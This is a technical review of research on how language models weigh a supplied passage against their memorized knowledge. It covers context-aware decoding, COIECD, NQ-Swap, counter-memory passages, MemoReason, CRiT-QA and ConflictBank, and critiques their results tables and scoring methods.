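Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a remedy that needs neither training nor a special prompt. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Their method, context-aware decoding, calculates these probabilities twice, with and without the passage, and favours tokens that the passage has made more likely. With *x* for the question, *c* for the passage and *y<sub>t</sub>* for the token at position *t*, the new probability is

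$$\tilde{p}(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \left( \frac{p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)^{\alpha}$$

The number α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the formula gives ordinary decoding, and Shi and colleagues used α = 1 for knowledge conflicts.

One of their examples asks how many World Cups Argentina has won. The passage lists 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model's training ended before the third win. Suppose that without the passage the model gives "two" a probability of 0.80, "three" 0.10 and everything else 0.10, and that with the passage these become 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Ordinary decoding still picks "two". With α = 1, each token's score is the square of its probability with the passage, divided by its probability without it:

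| Token | Without passage | With passage | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.80 = 0.31 | 16% |
| "three" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 / 0.10 = 1.60 | 80% |
| other | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10 | 5% |

"Three" now wins easily, although the passage alone had not made it the most likely answer.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, the swapped version of Natural Questions, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the substitute.

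| Model | Original passages, ordinary → context-aware | NQ-Swap, ordinary → context-aware |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 23.8% → 34.0% | 9.6% → 37.7% |
| OPT-30B | 29.4% → 35.5% | 14.7% → 29.0% |
| FLAN-T5-11B | 85.5% → 82.5% | 73.0% → 77.1% |

The nearly fourfold gain for LLaMA-30B is limited evidence about memory because, under ordinary decoding, the model gave the expected answer to less than a quarter of the questions even with the *original* passages. It therefore had general trouble producing short answers from a text. The results also omit the share of original answers, which is needed to calculate a memorization ratio. FLAN-T5, which had trained on Natural Questions, followed most swaps without help and lost accuracy on original passages.

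Newer models need the remedy less on this dataset. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, assigned a higher likelihood to the passage's answer than to the one from its memory on 88% of NQ-Swap items. This measure compares only two fixed answers and is easier to satisfy than an exact match.

### When there is no conflict to resolve

Context-aware decoding penalizes answers that were already likely without the passage, including correct ones. For example, the passage might lower the right answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.80 and raise a wrong name's from 0.02 to 0.15. With α = 1, the right answer scores 0.64 / 0.90 = 0.71 and the wrong one scores 0.0225 / 0.02 = 1.13, so the wrong answer ranks higher. NQ-Swap cannot reveal this problem because every passage in it contains a new answer.

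In *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for conflicts in original passages. They split Natural Questions into items that a model could answer closed-book, where passage and memory agree, and items that it could not, which they called conflicting. The second label is loose, since it also covers items for which the model has no remembered answer. They also proposed a decoder, COIECD, and compared it with the others. The table gives exact-match scores for LLaMA2-13B.

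| Test items | Ordinary | Context-aware | COIECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped passages | 61.7% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| Original passages, not known closed-book | 38.5% | 40.5% | 39.9% |
| Original passages, known items | 73.1% | 67.5% | 72.4% |

Context-aware decoding gained seven points on swapped passages but only two on the original passages that Yuan and colleagues labelled conflicting. It lost more than five points where there was no conflict. With FLAN-T5-3B, it did worse than ordinary decoding in all three rows and lost 16.5 points on known items. OPT-6.7B was an exception, with gains even on known items, but these made up fewer than 1% of its questions, or about 25.

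Swapped data can mislead someone choosing a decoder. By these figures, if a test mixed LLaMA2's known items with swapped passages, context-aware decoding would come out ahead once conflicts exceeded 44% of the total (5.55 / (5.55 + 7.09), using the unrounded loss and gain). If the conflicting passages were original instead, the threshold would be 73%. Yuan and colleagues ran such mixtures and found that context-aware decoding's score rose with the share of swapped passages, but did not rise in the same way with the share of original conflicting passages. They concluded that results on swapped data alone cannot establish how good a decoder is. Part of the difference may come from the questions, because swapped items all have short entity answers and the original ones do not.

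COIECD tries to apply the correction only where it is needed. For each candidate token, it compares how surprising the token is, given the passage, with how uncertain the model was without the passage, and it treats a large mismatch as a sign of conflict. The token has probability *p<sub>c</sub>* with the passage and *p*<sub>0</sub> without it. If there is no sign of conflict, the token's score is log *p*<sub>0</sub> + α(log *p<sub>c</sub>* − log *p*<sub>0</sub>), and otherwise it is log *p<sub>c</sub>* + α(log *p<sub>c</sub>* − log *p*<sub>0</sub>). At α = 1, the value the researchers used, the first expression reduces to log *p<sub>c</sub>*, which is ordinary decoding, and the second is context-aware decoding, so COIECD switches between the two. It kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss, but with passages from a real retriever its advantage over ordinary decoding shrank to 0.04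 points.

In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) found the same weakness when they tested decoders on questions that a model already answered correctly, with passages that either repeated the answer or mentioned something similar. In one case, the passage correctly named Michael Gambon as the second actor to play Dumbledore. The model already gave that answer and kept it under ordinary decoding, but context-aware decoding and two of its successors changed it to Richard Harris, the first actor.

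Tao and Agrawal added a rule that ignores the passage when it barely changes the model's predictions and the model is confident without it. Across three models, this improved context-aware decoding by 26 to 42 points on their test questions. Their full method used context-aware decoding's subtraction for only 1% to 2% of tokens. On a sample of 100 NQ-Swap items, the full method scored 51% and ordinary decoding scored 52%.

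### Tests that reward copying

A program that ignored the question and copied any name of the right type from a swapped passage would have a memorization ratio of zero, the same as a careful reader. The benchmark can't distinguish the two when the passage contains only one suitable name. RoBERTa already had a ratio of almost zero in 2021 because it could only copy answers from the passage.

Chen and colleagues showed that FiD did this to some extent. They changed the verb instead of the answer, so that "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" became "did not win" or "might win". The passage then no longer supported 1995 as the answer to when the team last won its division. Even when the program had altered every sentence that contained the answer, FiD with 100 passages still gave that answer in 71% to 87% of cases, depending on the type of edit. This reader, which had a memorization ratio of 3.6%,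 relied much more on the names in its passages than on what the passages asserted.

Remedies can train the same preference into a model. *Context-DPO* (2024) uses pairs of responses to passages with false facts, rewarding the response that follows the passage and penalizing the true one, which it labels "stubborn". This suits a user who wants a faithful summary of a document, but the training pairs include no case in which the model should not simply follow the passage.

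Training on swapped passages may also fail to prepare a model for other conflicts. Chen and colleagues trained a detector to withhold an answer when passages disagreed. After training on partly swapped passages, it scored 98.6% on other passages of that kind, but only 13.6% when the disagreement came from two valid readings of an ambiguous question and 28.6% when it came from Wikipedia pages of different dates. A detector trained on the ambiguous questions, with about a seventh as many examples, scored 79.8% on the Wikipedia pages.

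*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of remedies so far. It tests seven methods, including COIECD, fine-tuning and prompting, on 11 models from GPT-2 to GPT-4.1, using supporting, conflicting and irrelevant passages. When a passage is irrelevant, the model should give the same answer as it would without the passage, so always copying from the passage no longer earns full marks. Most of the methods could not handle all three types of passage, and many did better on the simple synthetic statements in CounterFact than on more realistic data.

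*CUB*'s conflicting Natural Questions passages come from entity substitution. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) found that the program had replaced only the first mention of the answer, so the original sometimes remained later in the passage. A Llama model given an instruction scored 85% on items where the original answer was gone and 61% where it remained. The paper also examined the successes of context-aware decoding at the stronger setting of α = 2. In a fifth to a quarter of them, the substitute appeared inside mangled text, which a search for the substitute's name would still count as correct.

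Passages without an answer remain a problem for current systems. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tested 39 models on the same questions with a passage that contained the answer and with one that did not. Most errors were made-up answers where the model should have declined. Training could correct this, but only if the answerable and unanswerable examples were well matched. When they came from different sources, models could learn to tell the datasets apart instead of checking whether the passage contained the answer. Neeman and colleagues had taken a similar risk in *DisentQA* by pairing questions with passages on unrelated topics, an approach they called simplistic.

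## From 2023: passages rewritten to be coherent

Xie and colleagues argued that models disregard swapped passages because the rest of the text still points to the original answer. In their example, the question is about the capital of the United States, and a program has replaced "Washington, D.C." with "London" in the passage. The passage now says London is the capital but lists the Washington Monument among its landmarks. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", which is weak evidence of how a model treats a believable document that contradicts its memory.

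Their solution was to have a language model write the contradicting passage from scratch. They called such a passage counter-memory.

### Building the contradiction around the model's own answer

Most of the questions came from PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions about people, places and works, generated from Wikidata. A second set, StrategyQA, has 2,290 true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether an NBA game could fit within the Six-Day War.

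The model first answers a closed-book question. It then writes a paragraph of background to support its answer, which is called the memory answer. When asked for the capital of the Kingdom of France, ChatGPT answered Paris and described the city's central location and long history as a royal center. Xie and colleagues dropped questions that the model declined to answer. They kept wrong answers because a model's memory also includes false information.

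Next, a program picks a counter-answer of the same type. If the memory answer is right, the program takes the answer to another PopQA question about the same relation. In one case, it replaced Paris with Néma, a town in Mauritania. If the memory answer is wrong, the program uses the true answer. For example, ChatGPT named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, so the counter-answer was the actual producer, Otto Preminger. A template turns the counter-answer into a claim, and ChatGPT writes a short passage supporting it. ChatGPT may invent evidence but is told to be as realistic as possible.

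The items then go through two checks. In the entailment check, DeBERTa-V2, a separate model trained to judge whether one text supports another, confirms that each passage supports its answer. It was right on 99% of 200 items that the researchers labeled by hand. In the answer-consistency check, the tested model reads its own background paragraph and answers the question again. If the answer changes, the item is dropped, since the first answer may have been a guess. ChatGPT failed this check on 4.7% of the PopQA items that reached it.

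For GPT-4, 9,544 PopQA questions remained after all the steps, compared with 7,949 for ChatGPT and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B, an open model. *LLM Knowledge Conflict*, the code repository from Xie, Zhang and colleagues, has a separate PopQA set for each of the eight models they tested. Using separate sets ensures that every passage contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give, which the 2021 filter did not ensure. But the models are tested on different questions, so small differences between their results may come from the questions.

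The design also mixes conflicts where the model's memory is right with conflicts where it is wrong. Before filtering, ChatGPT answered 44.6% of PopQA questions correctly and 44.4% incorrectly in the closed-book setting. A model that follows the passage therefore sometimes accepts a falsehood, such as Néma, and sometimes a correction, such as Otto Preminger.

### Swapped and generated passages compared

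At test time, the model chose between the memory answer, the counter-answer and "Uncertain". Xie and colleagues calculated the memorization ratio from these choices, treating the memory answer as the original and the counter-answer as the substitute.

Xie and colleagues compared entity-swapped passages with passages ChatGPT had written from scratch, using the same PopQA questions. With swapped passages, the models still tended to choose the memory answer, and larger models did so more. The researchers suggested that larger models are better at detecting incoherent sentences. The models mostly chose the counter-answer when ChatGPT had written the passage. The researchers concluded that models are highly receptive to a contradicting passage if it is coherent, and that the 2021 results had overstated how strongly models favor their memory.

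However, the swapped passages in this comparison were unusually hard to believe. Longpre and colleagues had edited passages written by people, whereas Xie and colleagues edited the background paragraph that the tested model had written to support its own answer. After the swap, the model still associates nearly all the remaining text in such a paragraph with the original answer.

Another experiment gave the models two passages, written by ChatGPT, that both supported the counter-answer. On PopQA, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4, and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2, the highest of the models tested. Coherent writing alone did not make every model follow the passages on StrategyQA, where the ratio reached 32.1% for Vicuna-33B and 44.9% for Vicuna-7B.

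### Evidence on both sides

The models behaved differently when the prompt also included a passage that supported the memory answer. The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA for different mixtures of passages. "1 of 3", for example, means that one passage supports the memory answer and two contradict it.

| Model | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% |
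| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 32.5% | 52.3% | 63.0% | 80.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 29.5% | 45.9% | 56.2% | 74.6% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 75.7% | 87.7% |

GPT-4's ratio rose from 8.9% with two counter-passages to 65.4% with one passage on each side. When two passages contradicted its memory and one agreed, it still kept the memory answer about half the time. Xie and colleagues called this confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that agrees with what one already believes.

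The rise is weak evidence of bias, because adding a passage that supports the memory answer should make any model choose that answer more often. A model with no preference would choose it about 50% of the time when the evidence is evenly split. By that standard, GPT-4 clearly favored its memory, but ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B leaned toward the counter-answer. Using memory to settle a tie between two documents, as Chen and colleagues had seen FiD do, also isn't obviously a fault. The ratio doesn't distinguish keeping a correct memory from keeping a false one.

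The two sides were not quite equal, because the answer-consistency check removed every background paragraph that failed to bring the model back to its memory answer, while no similar check removed counter-passages that failed to change the model's answer. In the larger mixtures, some of the added passages were Wikipedia text supporting the true answer, so part of the increase between "1 of 2" and "2 of 4" may come from the quality of the added passages instead of their number.

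A smaller experiment with ChatGPT gives better evidence of bias. With a full passage on each side, ChatGPT chose the memory answer in 42.7% of cases. Cutting the passage for the memory answer down to the bare answer barely changed the figure, to 43.9%, but cutting the counter-passage down in the same way raised it to 79.9%. Supporting detail therefore made a large difference only for the answer that contradicted ChatGPT's memory.

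For some models, the order of the passages mattered more than which one agreed with memory. These are the PopQA ratios with one passage on each side:

| Model | Memory passage first | Counter-passage first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.7% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| PaLM 2 | 38.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.3% | 82.8% |

Llama 2 7B usually chose whichever passage came last. Its ratio averaged 58% over both orders, eight points above an even split, but the order moved it by about 25 points in either direction. The order hardly affected GPT-4. However, GPT-4's ratio with passages in random order was 61.9% in the order experiment and 65.4% in the experiment on mixtures, for what seems to be the same setting. Differences of three or four points in these results are therefore hard to interpret.

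Preference for memory also grew with the popularity of the subject, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. For the most popular questions, GPT-4's ratio was about 80%. Xie and colleagues suggest that models form stronger beliefs about facts that appeared often in training. Models also tend to be right more often about popular subjects, so some of this preference may be justified. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) grouped questions by how strongly a model remembered the answer. Models answered from memory more often when the memory was stronger, whether the contradicting evidence stated the new answer directly or only implied it.

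### Other reasons why a generated passage might win

The passages that ChatGPT wrote differ from swapped ones in more than coherence. The passage about Néma calls it the capital of France four times in slightly different words, cites an official government website, and ends with the statement that there is no doubt about the matter. The London passage makes its claim once, in passing. If a model follows the Néma passage more readily, the repetition and the appeal to authority may be the reason. The Néma passage is also not very coherent, since it describes a Kingdom of France that has both a royal palace and a website.

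Length and detail may also matter. When Xie and colleagues grouped ChatGPT's answers by the relative length of the two passages, it tended to choose the answer with the longer passage. Coherence also makes it hard to explain the experiment with bare answers, where ChatGPT seldom accepted a claim that contradicted its memory, even though a bare claim has no surrounding text that could clash with it. *Memory vs. Context* found that even text on an unrelated subject can sometimes have the effect of a coherent supporting passage in the larger models of one family, Pythia, but not consistently in others.

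A low ratio can also result from indiscriminate copying. In another test, the researchers gave models one irrelevant passage and included an answer from it among the options. Llama 2 7B chose that answer 92.4% of the time, although it had a memory answer to every question. Its ratio of 2.6% with two counter-passages is therefore poor evidence that their content overrode its memory. ChatGPT chose the irrelevant answer in 18.2% of cases and "Uncertain" in 72.0%.

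Multiple choice solved a scoring problem, since models writing freely often mention both answers. But it prevented a model from reporting what the passage claims and adding that the claim is wrong. The instructions were also ambiguous. When all the evidence contradicted the model's memory, the prompt included an instruction to answer from the given information "and your knowledge", which makes "Washington, D.C." a reasonable answer for the passage about London.

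Models can also follow a passage that still contains clues to the original entity after the swap. GPT-3 usually did so when given Si and colleagues' worked examples, and Zhou and colleagues made another model do so more often just by rewording the prompt. The clues may make a passage less believable, but models can often still follow it when the prompt shows which source the user wants.

Xie and colleagues also read 50 cases in which a model had kept its memory answer despite a generated passage. They could explain 34 by an ambiguous counter-passage, a conflict with common sense or a question that gave away its own answer. One passage claimed that snow is black but also explained that ice crystals make it look white. Another claimed that the basketball tournament EuroBasket 1953 was a cycling event. A third presented the horror film *The Fly* as a romance but still mentioned its teleportation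 device and elements of science fiction and horror. Some generated passages were thus incoherent in the same way as swapped ones.

Coherence is plausibly part of the explanation, but this comparison doesn't isolate it. A cleaner test would keep length, tone and number of mentions the same and vary only whether the other details fit the new answer. Model-written passages became common anyway, and ConflictBank used them in 2024.

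### Replacing every linked detail

Another way to remove the leftover clues is to keep the original text but replace everything connected with the answer. *MemoReason* does this with the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as companies, space missions and natural disasters, with 12 questions for each. A program makes ten fictitious versions of every document and its questions, which gives 12,000 fictitious questions to compare with the 1,200 real ones.

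The replacements follow rules written for each document. If a country gets an invented name, the word for its people changes to match. If a text mentions fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must also add up. Dates keep their order, and ages stay within a believable range. Descriptions that only one real person could fit, such as "the greatest sprinter", become vaguer. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, rules and questions, and 15 people then checked them. They corrected almost half of the questions and answers, and the work took about 200 hours.

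One fictitious document describes the liberation of "Velanthor" in 1938 and the formation of the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" in 1949, and the model has to work out how many years passed between them. Nothing the model learned in training contradicts this document, because neither Velanthor nor the council exists. The main comparison therefore removes the conflict between passage and memory and measures how much models benefit from familiar subjects.

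Each document has twelve questions. The replacements change the answers to four of them and don't affect the answers to another four, and the document doesn't contain the answers to the remaining four. The last column of the table covers only changed answers that require arithmetic, work with dates or some other inference.

| Model | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, fictitious | Drop, all questions (points) | Drop, reasoning with changed answers (points) |
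|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.37 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 3.38 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 2.95 | 6.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 89.08% | 86.34% | 2.74 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.34 | 6.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 5.31 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.37 | 6.6 |
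| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 2.83 | 7.8 |

All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents. The error rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of them, rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo 3 7B Instruct on inferences that involved neither arithmetic nor dates. More reasoning didn't remove the gap. For GPT-OSS 20B, it was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at the highest.

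If models answered from memory instead of from the fictitious documents, their errors should often match the real answers. *MemoReason* calls the frequency of such errors the shortcut rate and reports rates of 1.0% to 3.2% on reasoning questions. This is weak evidence on its own, because a question about Velanthor does not prompt a model to recall the real country. A follow-up experiment kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, which restored the conflict between document and memory. The shortcut rates for the four models tested were still only 2.0% to 3.2%.

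These rates are averaged over questions, and a question with no errors counts as zero, which lowers the average. In the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 307 errors in 3,000 answers and had a rate of 2.84%. Depending on how the errors were distributed across questions, between about 3% and 28% of them could have been the real answer. The main results seem to use the same kind of average, because they report a rate of 1.0% for Claude's 41 errors on simple look-up questions, and 1.0% of 41 is less than half an answer.

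However, the averaging does mean that the share of all answers that repeat the original can't be higher than the published rate, because each question has ten versions and at most ten can fail. In the follow-up, that share was therefore at most about 3% for each of the four models. The models rarely recited the original answer in this test, even if doing so may explain more of the errors than *MemoReason* suggests.

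It's less clear why the fictitious documents are harder. If exposure in training were the reason, documents with more common names should show larger drops. *MemoReason* looked for this pattern in OLMo 3 7B Think and found no clear relationship. Invented names may simply be harder to keep track of. The evidence that conflict adds to the difficulty is also weak. Accuracy dipped only slightly on partly fictitious documents. Once everything was replaced, six of the seven models tested recovered by less than one point, and the seventh hardly changed. *MemoReason* does not claim that these recoveries are statistically significant.

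### Replacing a chain of facts

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) replaced several linked facts but left the question unchanged, so the question is still about the real subject and the conflict with memory remains. It started from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four facts from different paragraphs. One question is who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, which a language model can answer from memory ("Mike Medavoy").

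For a question about who founded a film's distributor, the *CRiT-QA* method replaces both the distributor and its founder with invented ones, because changing only the founder's name would leave the real company in the text as a clue. A language model then rewrites the supporting paragraphs to fit the new chain, changing sentence structure and narrative where necessary. It also writes distractor paragraphs for false chains that branch off from the correct one at different steps. A question with four steps gets four false chains.

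Yun and colleagues tested ten models, telling each to answer only from the supplied text. For two of the models, they measured the effect of each change separately, using exact match.

| Text supplied | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 34.96% | 59.08% |
| Rewritten paragraphs | 24.77% | 50.86% |
| Rewritten paragraphs and distractors | 19.30% | 47.74% |
| None | 0.00% | 0.00% |

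Replacing the chain lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8.2 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 10.2. The distractors appear to have lowered Gemini's score by another 3.1 points, but that figure is based on a score of 47.74% on the full test, and the main results list 44.27%. The lower score fits better with the results by number of steps, where Gemini never exceeded 45.13%. If it is correct, the distractors lowered Gemini's score by about 6.6 points. GPT-4o scored 43.84% on two-step questions and 31.85% on four-step questions, which combine a longer chain with more distractors.

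Yun and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on the rewritten paragraphs to the difficulty of overriding memorized facts, but they report only how often models were right, which isn't enough to establish the cause. A wrong answer could be the original one, a name from the wrong step or a badly worded version of the correct one. Models scored zero without any text, which confirms that they can't guess the invented answers, but that score doesn't measure how often they gave the original ones.

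The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes. The pipeline is fully automated, and the human checkers for *MemoReason* had to correct nearly half of the questions and answers that an AI agent had drafted. Unfamiliar names could account for much of Gemini's 8.2-point loss. The models in *MemoReason* lost a similar 6.5 to 8.1 points on reasoning questions when there was no real fact to override, though the tests differ in their questions and scoring. Counting how many of the wrong answers on *CRiT-QA* are the original MuSiQue answers would show how much of the loss comes from recall.

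## 2024: ConflictBank and conflicts built from Wikidata facts

Xie and colleagues needed a separate set of passages for each model they tested, because they built each contradiction from that model's own answer. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, started from Wikidata instead and built one dataset for all models. It contains 7,453,853 claims, each paired with a passage, and 553,117 multiple-choice questions. It also covers two sources of conflict that earlier benchmarks had mostly left out, passages about a later date and passages about a different person with the same name.

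### One award, four passages

A Wikidata fact links a subject to an object through a relation. For example, the relation "award received" links Anne Hathaway to the Primetime Emmy Award. Su and colleagues took facts with the 100 most common relations and kept only one for each subject-relation pair. They wrote each fact as (*s*, *r*, *o*, *s<sub>d</sub>*, *o<sub>d</sub>*), where *s<sub>d</sub>* and *o<sub>d</sub>* are short descriptions of the subject and object, such as "American actress". They then used templates to turn each fact into a claim and a question, such as "Which award did Anne Hathaway receive?"

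A program then made three altered versions. The misinformation version replaces the object *o* with *o′*, taken from another fact with the same relation. The temporal version also adds a future date. The semantic version gives the subject a new description that suits *o′*, so the name now refers to somebody else. For Hathaway, the substitute is the Hugo Award, a prize for science fiction and fantasy.

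| Version | Claim | What the passage describes |
|---|---|---|
| True | Hathaway received a Primetime Emmy | The actress wins in 2010 for a voice role in *The Simpsons* |
| Misinformation | Hathaway received a Hugo | The actress wins for her first novel, *Stellar Echoes* |
| Temporal | Hathaway received a Hugo on 20 April 2033 | The actress writes the novel in 2032 and wins the next year |
| Semantic | Hathaway received a Hugo | A writer named Anne Hathaway wins in 2023 |

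Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote the new descriptions and all the passages. It was prompted to write each passage as a Wikipedia entry, a news report or part of a book. For misinformation in the form of news, it was told to invent interviews, events and data. The resulting report on Hathaway's Hugo Award quotes both her and a fellow novelist.

This example comes from the preprint. Su and colleagues presented a revised version at NeurIPS in December 2024. In its appendix, the claim for 2033 names the Hugo, but the passage mistakenly describes a Nobel Prize ceremony, and the Nobel is not among the answer options.

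### From 2.9 million facts to 553,117 questions

Three filters removed bad passages. The first searched for phrases such as "I apologize", which showed that Llama had refused to write the text. The second was the entailment check from Xie and colleagues, which confirms that a passage supports its claim. The third was a classifier, trained on Xie and colleagues' data, that judges whether an altered passage contradicts the true one. It was right on more than 95% of 200 hand-checked examples. A fact became a question only if all four of its passages passed the filters.

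| Passages left | True | Misinformation | Temporal | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 2,863,205 | 2,863,205 | 2,863,205 | 2,863,205 |
| After removing refusals | 2,687,972 | 2,601,469 | 2,535,547 | 2,657,879 |
| After the entailment check | 1,991,218 | 1,878,340 | 1,650,026 | 1,934,269 |
| After the contradiction check | 553,117 | 553,117 | 553,117 | 553,117 |

The 7.45 million total is the sum of the third row. It includes almost two million true passages, and only about 30% of it belongs to complete sets that also passed the contradiction check.

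Five volunteers then read 200 examples and found one that was ambiguous. Its misinformation passage was supposed to say that the engineer Daniel Rousse worked for the Technical University of Liberec. Instead, it says that he earned his doctorate there and is now a professor at the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal, which is the original answer. The example had passed both automatic checks, and Su and colleagues kept it. A careful reader would choose the Montreal school, which the test would count as answering from memory.

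### Choosing between four letters

Each question offers the original answer, the substitute and two other options, one of which is "uncertain" in the published example. Su and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens "(A)", "(B)", "(C)" and "(D)" and recorded the most probable option, instead of having the model write an answer. Before calculating memorization ratios, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly both closed-book and with the true passage.

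This scoring is fast, but it records a choice even when the model would not have made one. Suppose a model gives "(A)" a probability of 6%, "(B)" 3%, and most of the rest to words that would begin a full sentence. The test records A, though the model might have written that the passage looks unreliable. The test also treats a preference of 51% to 49% the same as one of 99% to 1%.

Multiple choice also weakens the closed-book check. A model that has memorized half the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest would get 62.5% right, so a fifth of its "known" items would be lucky guesses. A bias toward one letter could do more damage. If a model picks B whenever it has not memorized the answer, the check keeps the unmemorized questions whose original answer is B. When two passages later disagree, the same bias produces the original answer again, which looks like a firm memory.

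### One passage, then one on each side

Su and colleagues tested twelve open models, from Qwen1.5-0.5B to Qwen1.5-72B. When the only passage contradicted a model's memory, every memorization ratio was below 50%, and the ratios for the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 models were all below 10%. Llama 2 70B's ratio was 9.45% for misinformation, 7.77% for temporal conflicts and 3.73% for semantic conflicts.

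Both versions of the paper cite these three percentages while discussing the two-passage test, but they can't be results from that test. The chart for that test starts at 50% and shows an average of 65.48% for Llama 2 70B, while its one-passage chart runs from 0% to 10%.

In the two-passage test, the model received the true passage and an altered one in random order. These are the ratios, averaged over the three types of conflict:

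| Family | Memorization ratio by model size |
|---|---|
| Gemma | 76.5% (2B), 70.1% (7B) |
| Llama 2 | 77.0% (7B), 71.9% (13B), 65.5% (70B) |
| Llama 3 | 75.0% (8B), 68.3% (70B) |
| Qwen1.5 | 77.3% (0.5B), 69.7% (4B), 69.5% (7B), 64.5% (14B), 60.2% (72B) |

The ratio fell with size in all four families, and Su and colleagues concluded that larger models are more susceptible to conflicting knowledge. But the larger models' ratios were also closer to an even split, so those models were less biased. Whether they were also worse depends on the type of conflict. Switching from the Emmy to an invented Hugo is a mistake, but the temporal and semantic passages may not contradict the Emmy.

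As in Xie and colleagues' tests, each model also had its own set of questions. Larger models usually store more obscure facts, and may store many of them only weakly. This would lower their average ratio even if they handled well-known facts exactly as smaller models do. Comparing the models only on questions that all of them could answer from memory would remove this difference.

The order of the passages had a larger effect than model size.

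| Model | Altered passage last | True passage last | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 59.7% | 80.9% | 70.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.0% | 92.8% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.1% | 84.4% | 68.3% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 40.9% | 78.2% | 59.7% |

All four models favored the later passage, as Llama 2 7B had in Xie and colleagues' test. Su and colleagues add that larger models do this more, based on a comparison of two sizes of Llama 2. With the altered passage last, the ratio was 56.4% for the 7B model and 39.0% for the 70B model. If the 7B model's random-order ratio of 77.0% is the average of both orders, its ratio with the true passage last was about 97.5%, compared with 92.8% for the 70B model. Most of the drop between the two sizes therefore came from cases where the altered passage was last.

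The NeurIPS version added a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 200 randomly chosen items. With one passage, its ratios were 5.4% for misinformation, 5.55% for temporal conflicts and 2.86% for semantic conflicts. With two passages, they were 74.07%, 67.74% and 78.26%. The paper says semantic conflicts gave the lowest ratio in both tests, but they gave the highest with two passages. These differences probably mean little, because only a few dozen answers of each type may have counted. The two-passage percentages are exactly what 20 of 27, 21 of 31 and 18 of 23 answers would produce. With samples that small, each percentage would have a margin of error of about 17 points.

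### Passages that contradict nothing

Neither a Hugo Award that Anne Hathaway wins in 2033 nor one won by a writer of the same name changes which awards the actress has won so far. If the only passage in the prompt is about the writer, the question is most naturally about her too, and "Hugo" is correct. The semantic ratio of 3.73% for Llama 2 70B may therefore largely reflect correct reading. The temporal case is less clear because the question gives no date. The correct answer is "Emmy" if the question refers to the present and "Hugo" if it refers to the time in the passage.

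Even the misinformation passage doesn't necessarily contradict Hathaway's Emmy, since one person can win both awards. The program skips any substitute that Wikidata lists as another true answer, which keeps it from presenting an award she really won as false, but this doesn't make the two awards incompatible. Other ConflictBank questions can also have several true answers, such as which organization a person worked for, which club someone belongs to, or which town is twinned with another.

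Su and colleagues instead attribute the low temporal and semantic ratios to confusion, writing that implicit conflicts that seem reasonable "cause more confusion than explicit factual errors". Their follow-up suggests that the models were less confused than this implies. They repeated the two-passage test but added the year to temporal questions and a description of the subject to semantic ones, so that each question clearly matched the altered passage.

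| Model | Ratio, plain question | Ratio, question with the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70.3% | 30.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.5% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 59.1% | 11.0% |

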